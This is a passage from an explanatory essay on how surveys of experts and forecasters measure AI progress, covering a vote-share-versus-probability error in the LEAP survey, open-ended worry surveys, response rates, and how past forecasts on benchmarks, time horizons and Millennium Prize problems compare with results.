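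According to the same reply, some respondents thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, so the question mixes judgements of the present with forecasts. Suppose one panelist thinks AI could already do everything in the slow scenario in 2025 and will now stall, while another thinks AI was far from it then but will get there through five years of steady progress. Both would choose "slow", although the first expects no progress and the second expects a lot. A commenter on the post suggested asking about current abilities separately and defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025.

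Each scenario also combines abilities that may not advance together. By 2030, AI might write software better than in the moderate scenario while robots still struggle with dishwashers. Panelists were told to pick the scenario that fitted best overall, so two people who expected the same future could choose differently because one gave more weight to robots.

### A share of votes is not a probability

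The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each of the three scenarios at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute mistook these expected shares for probabilities when it first reported the results, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ widely, since a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

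The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, identified three questions that are easy to mix up:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked for the percentage of the panel. A footnote in the report described the question about the most common choice, and the main text presented the result as the probability of rapid progress.

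To see how the answers can differ, imagine a panelist who sees a 60% chance of a world in which 80% of the panel chooses "slow", and a 40% chance of a world in which only 10% does. The share this panelist should expect is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.52

The panelist gives the slow world a 60% chance but should answer 52%. According to titotal, LEAP scores the question by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which rewards giving the expected share. But someone who misread the question and answered 60% would have an average squared error of 0.124 instead of 0.118, so prizes for accuracy give panelists little reason to notice the mistake.

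Working backwards from a share to a probability requires knowing how the panelist expects others to vote. Let *a* be the share who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it otherwise. If the panelist expects a share *s* overall, the probability of rapid progress is

*p* = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

The experts' average of 23% is compatible with quite different probabilities:

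| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Choose "rapid" if it isn't (*b*) | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |

The share equals the probability in the first row because the panel is unanimous and always right. This also answers one of Bouchard's objections. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Since nearly all or none would say so, Bouchard thought people should answer 0% or 100%, whatever probability they had in mind. But if the organisers score by squared error, someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption does best to answer 51%. Vote shares therefore work well for eruptions, but less well for AI progress, because the panel may still disagree in 2030 about what has happened.

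After Bouchard and titotal raised the problem, the institute corrected its report and its announcement. By 2 December 2025, the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had presented the 23% as the chance experts gave the technology leaders' timeline.

The new wording matches the question, but panelists may have answered a different one. The question and its descriptions fill three and a half pages, and a superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. If the people who wrote the report could mix up the three questions, many respondents probably did too. The 23% may therefore average some people's expected vote shares with other people's probabilities.

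Asking about votes is still useful because nobody can objectively check in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the organisers can count how many panelists say it was and reward accurate predictions. Ezra Karger of the institute argued that even a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can give a useful forecast when asked about his peers. titotal replied that a single question can't separate what people think of AI from what they think of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think that panelists choose at random.

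titotal proposed asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and then adding one or two questions about the panel that the organisers can score. This would make the survey longer, but it would show what the experts believe as well as how well they predict one another. The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach in its spring 2026 question about AGI. Because panelists gave the chance of a majority verdict instead of a vote share, the answer is a true probability, and the organisers can still check the outcome.

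The mistake was in one of 18 questions. Karger argued that it didn't much affect the report's main findings, each of which drew on several kinds of evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest.

### Asking what worries people, and asking about extinction

A survey can also leave out the answer options. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

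The 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% that Grace and colleagues found is a median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, so neither can be used to confirm or refute the other. Suppose 100 researchers all see a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI floods the internet with misinformation. If a survey asks for the probability of extinction, the median is 5%. If it asks for their greatest worry, all 100 may name misinformation, because they expect to live through it.

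O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks. It is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but little evidence of how likely they think it is. The 5% is good evidence of how likely they think extinction is, but little evidence of how they rank it against other concerns. AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction, as the answers to the open question also showed.

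Open answers also have a weakness, because researchers must decide how finely to sort them. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are separate categories. Together with existential risk they add up to 12.0%, slightly more than malicious use, although the true share may be lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Merging categories can make other worries look larger too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

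The same survey shows how much a list can change the ranking of harms. When researchers ticked possible harms on a list, the use of data without consent was among the top three. In the open answers, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. The list probably reminded people of a harm they took seriously but would not have thought of first. They could also tick several harms on the list, while the open question asked for only one main worry. Similarly, a direct question about extinction gets answers from people who might never have brought it up.

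The two teams also disagree about the quality of each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts criticised O'Donovan's survey in October 2025, after an earlier report on it, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), had appeared. It put that survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%. The difference depends on whom you count:

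| Share of people invited who | O'Donovan and colleagues | Expert Survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7.6% (7,595 of 99,516) | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% (5,318) | 14% |
| Were in the final sample | 4.3% (4,260) | 15% |

The 7.6% includes everyone who started, among them more than 3,000 people whose answers the team didn't analyse, while the 4% includes only the final sample. The Expert Survey's rate is two to three and a half times as high, depending on which definition you use. The Expert Survey paid people to take part, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues offered nothing.

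AI Impacts also complained that O'Donovan's team had excluded 20% of the completed surveys and had not clearly explained how it chose whom to invite. The 2026 paper addresses much of this. The team drew names at random from people who had written AI papers in a large online archive, and it kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box.

Low response rates could have biased either result, but the difference between 3.4% and 5% can be explained without them. A better test would ask the same researchers both questions, with a random half answering the open question first. This would show how many of those who give extinction a 5% chance also call it their greatest worry, and whether reading about extinction makes people more likely to name it.

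## Which answers have matched what AI systems went on to do?

Anyone can check a forecast that names a date and a clearly defined result. If a panelist says that AI will complete three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, METR's tests can show whether the forecast was right. Later events can't settle whether a field has covered 30% of the distance to human level, which level AI has reached on a scale, or whether AI is moving too fast. The track record therefore consists almost entirely of forecasts about particular tasks, test scores and dates.

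A single result is also weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance hasn't made a mistake just because it happens, since about one in ten such events should. Judging a group's accuracy takes many forecasts, but forecasts about AI are rarely independent, because one strong new model can settle several at once.

### The longest time horizon in 2026

In spring 2026, experts surveyed by LEAP gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The experts' median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months from the record of 1.5 hours. METR's result for Mythos, 3 hours 6 minutes, came out three days before the survey closed.

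The final figure can't be lower than that, so the public's median is already too low. The experts' median will also be too low if the record rises by at least 18 minutes in the rest of the year, which seems likely because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

The May result appears to be the latest at 80% success, and a precise update may be hard to get. METR (2026) warned in January that its collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not yet do. A test without enough hard tasks can show that a system's time horizon is long, but not how long. Whatever the final number is, the half-hour gap between the groups' medians is small compared with the rise from a single new model.

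### Two Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

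In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists had estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems. The table also shows forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
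|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | Not given | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

The groups' medians were nearly the same (superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2030), so the question can't show which group forecasts better. Individual experts disagreed with each other far more than the groups did, and their reasons are easier to compare with what happened.

Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who thought a solution to one problem might be a year to a year and a half away. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. These panelists were right about the problem and only a few months off on the date, although OpenAI solved it first. Panelists with low forecasts doubted that current AI could produce the deep new ideas such problems seemed to need. One quoted the Clay Institute's president,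 who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Mathematicians are still working out how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains, but AI did not need a fundamentally different design to help find it.

People closer to the work were surprised too. OpenAI had started its model on all six open Millennium problems on 1 September, and its researcher Noam Brown said that the company "didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams notes that superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth survey gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

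### When does a problem count as solved?

LEAP's question follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. A proof from 2026 can't meet these conditions before late 2028. The question will therefore resolve as "no" for 2027, even though AI has already done what most people would take the question to mean.

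Mayland gave 2027 only a 2% chance because he had read the rules. Someone who gave it 50% because they thought AI would soon be good enough at mathematics was right about AI but will score poorly.

The result for 2030 also depends on publishers. A solution must be published by the end of 2028 to leave time for the two-year wait, but Alpöge released computer code without a conventional paper. The institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, came seven years after publication. If the institute accepts one of the AI proofs by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% will have a squared error of 0.36 and the median expert's 20% will have one of 0.64. If it takes longer, the errors will be 0.16 and 0.04, and the expert will look like the better forecaster even though AI's abilities in 2026 are the same in both cases.

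The words "substantially assist" are also open to dispute. Five specialists would have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, some specialists may say that people could have solved the problem without Claude.

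The dispute over Navier–Stokes is about what counts as the problem. The Clay Institute poses it in four versions, and OpenAI's system settled the two that amount to a disproof. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official wording allows. Scientific American notes that many experts think of the problem without this force, so some may say that OpenAI found a loophole. Quanta Magazine treated the matter as settled in its headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

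A Metaculus question (2024) asks when an AI system "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof would probably not count because Alpöge guided the work, but the Navier–Stokes proof could count once a journal publishes it.

The wording of a question therefore affects both how people answer it and how somebody later decides what happened. Forecasters who read the rules closely were answering a different question from those who pictured a breakthrough, and the median combines their answers.

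### Milestones from the expert surveys

The Expert Survey's forecasts for single tasks have the longest record. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander checked 32 milestones from the 2016 and 2022 rounds. He graded them himself, drawing on the rulings of three judges, and called the exercise "hard and subjective".

At first the 2016 forecasts looked "just right" to him. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one milestone, beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which the researchers were 90% sure AI would reach it.

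On a strict reading of the dates in Alexander's table, eight milestones were late instead of six, but three of the eight were late by a year or less. The overdue ones included folding laundry and telephone banking.

The 2022 forecasts changed his mind, because nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. AI had already reached three of them before the survey went out. For instance, a poker program had beaten champions in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. Researchers had expected another five to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey closed.

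Nine milestones came early and none came late, but the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so none could have been late by June 2023. The low probabilities are better evidence of a mistake. Even if each of the 32 milestones had had a 10% chance of arriving by then, we would expect about three to have arrived, not nine.

Alexander suspected that the researchers' success in 2016 had been partly luck. People may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, and give the same number whenever they are asked. "About seven years" was a good answer for history essays in 2016 but a bad one in 2022. The median dates typically moved by three years between the two surveys. They would have moved six years later if everyone had answered this way, and not at all if nobody had and there had been no news.

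The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Some of the grading is open to dispute. In his table for 2016, Alexander counts transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video as achieved, but in his table for 2022 he lists both as not yet achieved. The number of early milestones would fall to four for 2016 if both were treated as unachieved, or come to eleven for 2022 if both were treated as achieved.

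The largest errors appeared after Alexander's check, in mathematics. The median researcher in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. The median was 2037 in the 2022 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date for solving a long-standing open problem was 2050. The proofs of 2026 came 11 to 40 years before these dates. Nobody seems to have graded the whole list again. A new count could move the 2016 tally in either direction, because nine of the milestones still open in 2023 had median dates of 2026.

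### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Short-term forecasts of test scores have done much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

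| Measure | Figure shown in the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
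| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Early respondents had a harder task than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The score then rose by about 17 points in a year. At that pace, it would have passed the LEAP public panel's median forecast for 2030 (50%) in mid-2026 and would reach the experts' forecast (75%) in early 2028.

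Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the error came mostly from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Public concern, by contrast, rose far less than they expected.

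People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected it later. The second group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Has any group or format been consistently closer?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts' forecasts about AI were closer to what happened than superforecasters' were. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the outcomes that later occurred on four tests. The experts gave an average of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

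The tournament's climate experts also expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Expecting rapid change makes forecasts more accurate when a technology moves fast, so the AI results alone can't show that the experts understood AI better.

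Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. The superforecasters' date looks the closest of the three, though the survey asked when AI would beat the benchmark rather than match it.

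Metaculus found a similar tie in its own contest. In summer 2026, its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson) contains the full series.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, had warned that an early AI win on ForecastBench might mean little. The human baseline comes from a single round in 2024, and with many AI systems entering every two weeks, one might beat it by luck. Some of the superforecasters who gave early dates made the same points, so their forecast of 2028 partly reflected the test's design.

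The public has the weakest record, though the evidence is limited. In the 2022 tournament, a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored well below the other two groups across all topics. LEAP's public panel was the least accurate on the time horizon by a small margin, but it did no worse than the experts on the Millennium problems.

No one seems to have compared the accuracy of the question formats on a full set of AI milestones. In Alexander's one example, from 2016, researchers who named years expected AI to have an even chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes by 2020, while those who gave percentages put that point at 2026. By his grading, AI managed it in 2021. Naming years usually produces earlier dates, so that format will look more accurate whenever AI progresses faster than people expect. The record so far comes mostly from a decade of fast progress, and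 the format would look less accurate in a slow one.

Combining forecasts has a clearer benefit. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Individuals failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

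### From test scores to the overall stage

By late 2026, AI had solved or helped solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once. AI systems forecast world events about as well as skilled professionals. They could do simple office work on a computer and many software tasks that take a person three hours. Williams adds that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, because the ability to prove theorems may not carry over far beyond mathematics and programming.

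People can agree on every item in that summary and still disagree about how far along AI is. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Even if both predict next year's scores correctly, they will still disagree about when AGI will arrive. This would explain why forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones were almost equally accurate about 2025.

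In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with the chance they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to prefer someone's view of catastrophic risk.

One of the tournament's questions about the overall stage of AI progress does set a deadline, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The organisers will be able to score these forecasts, but the outcome will depend on Bostrom's standard for AGI as well as on what AI can do.
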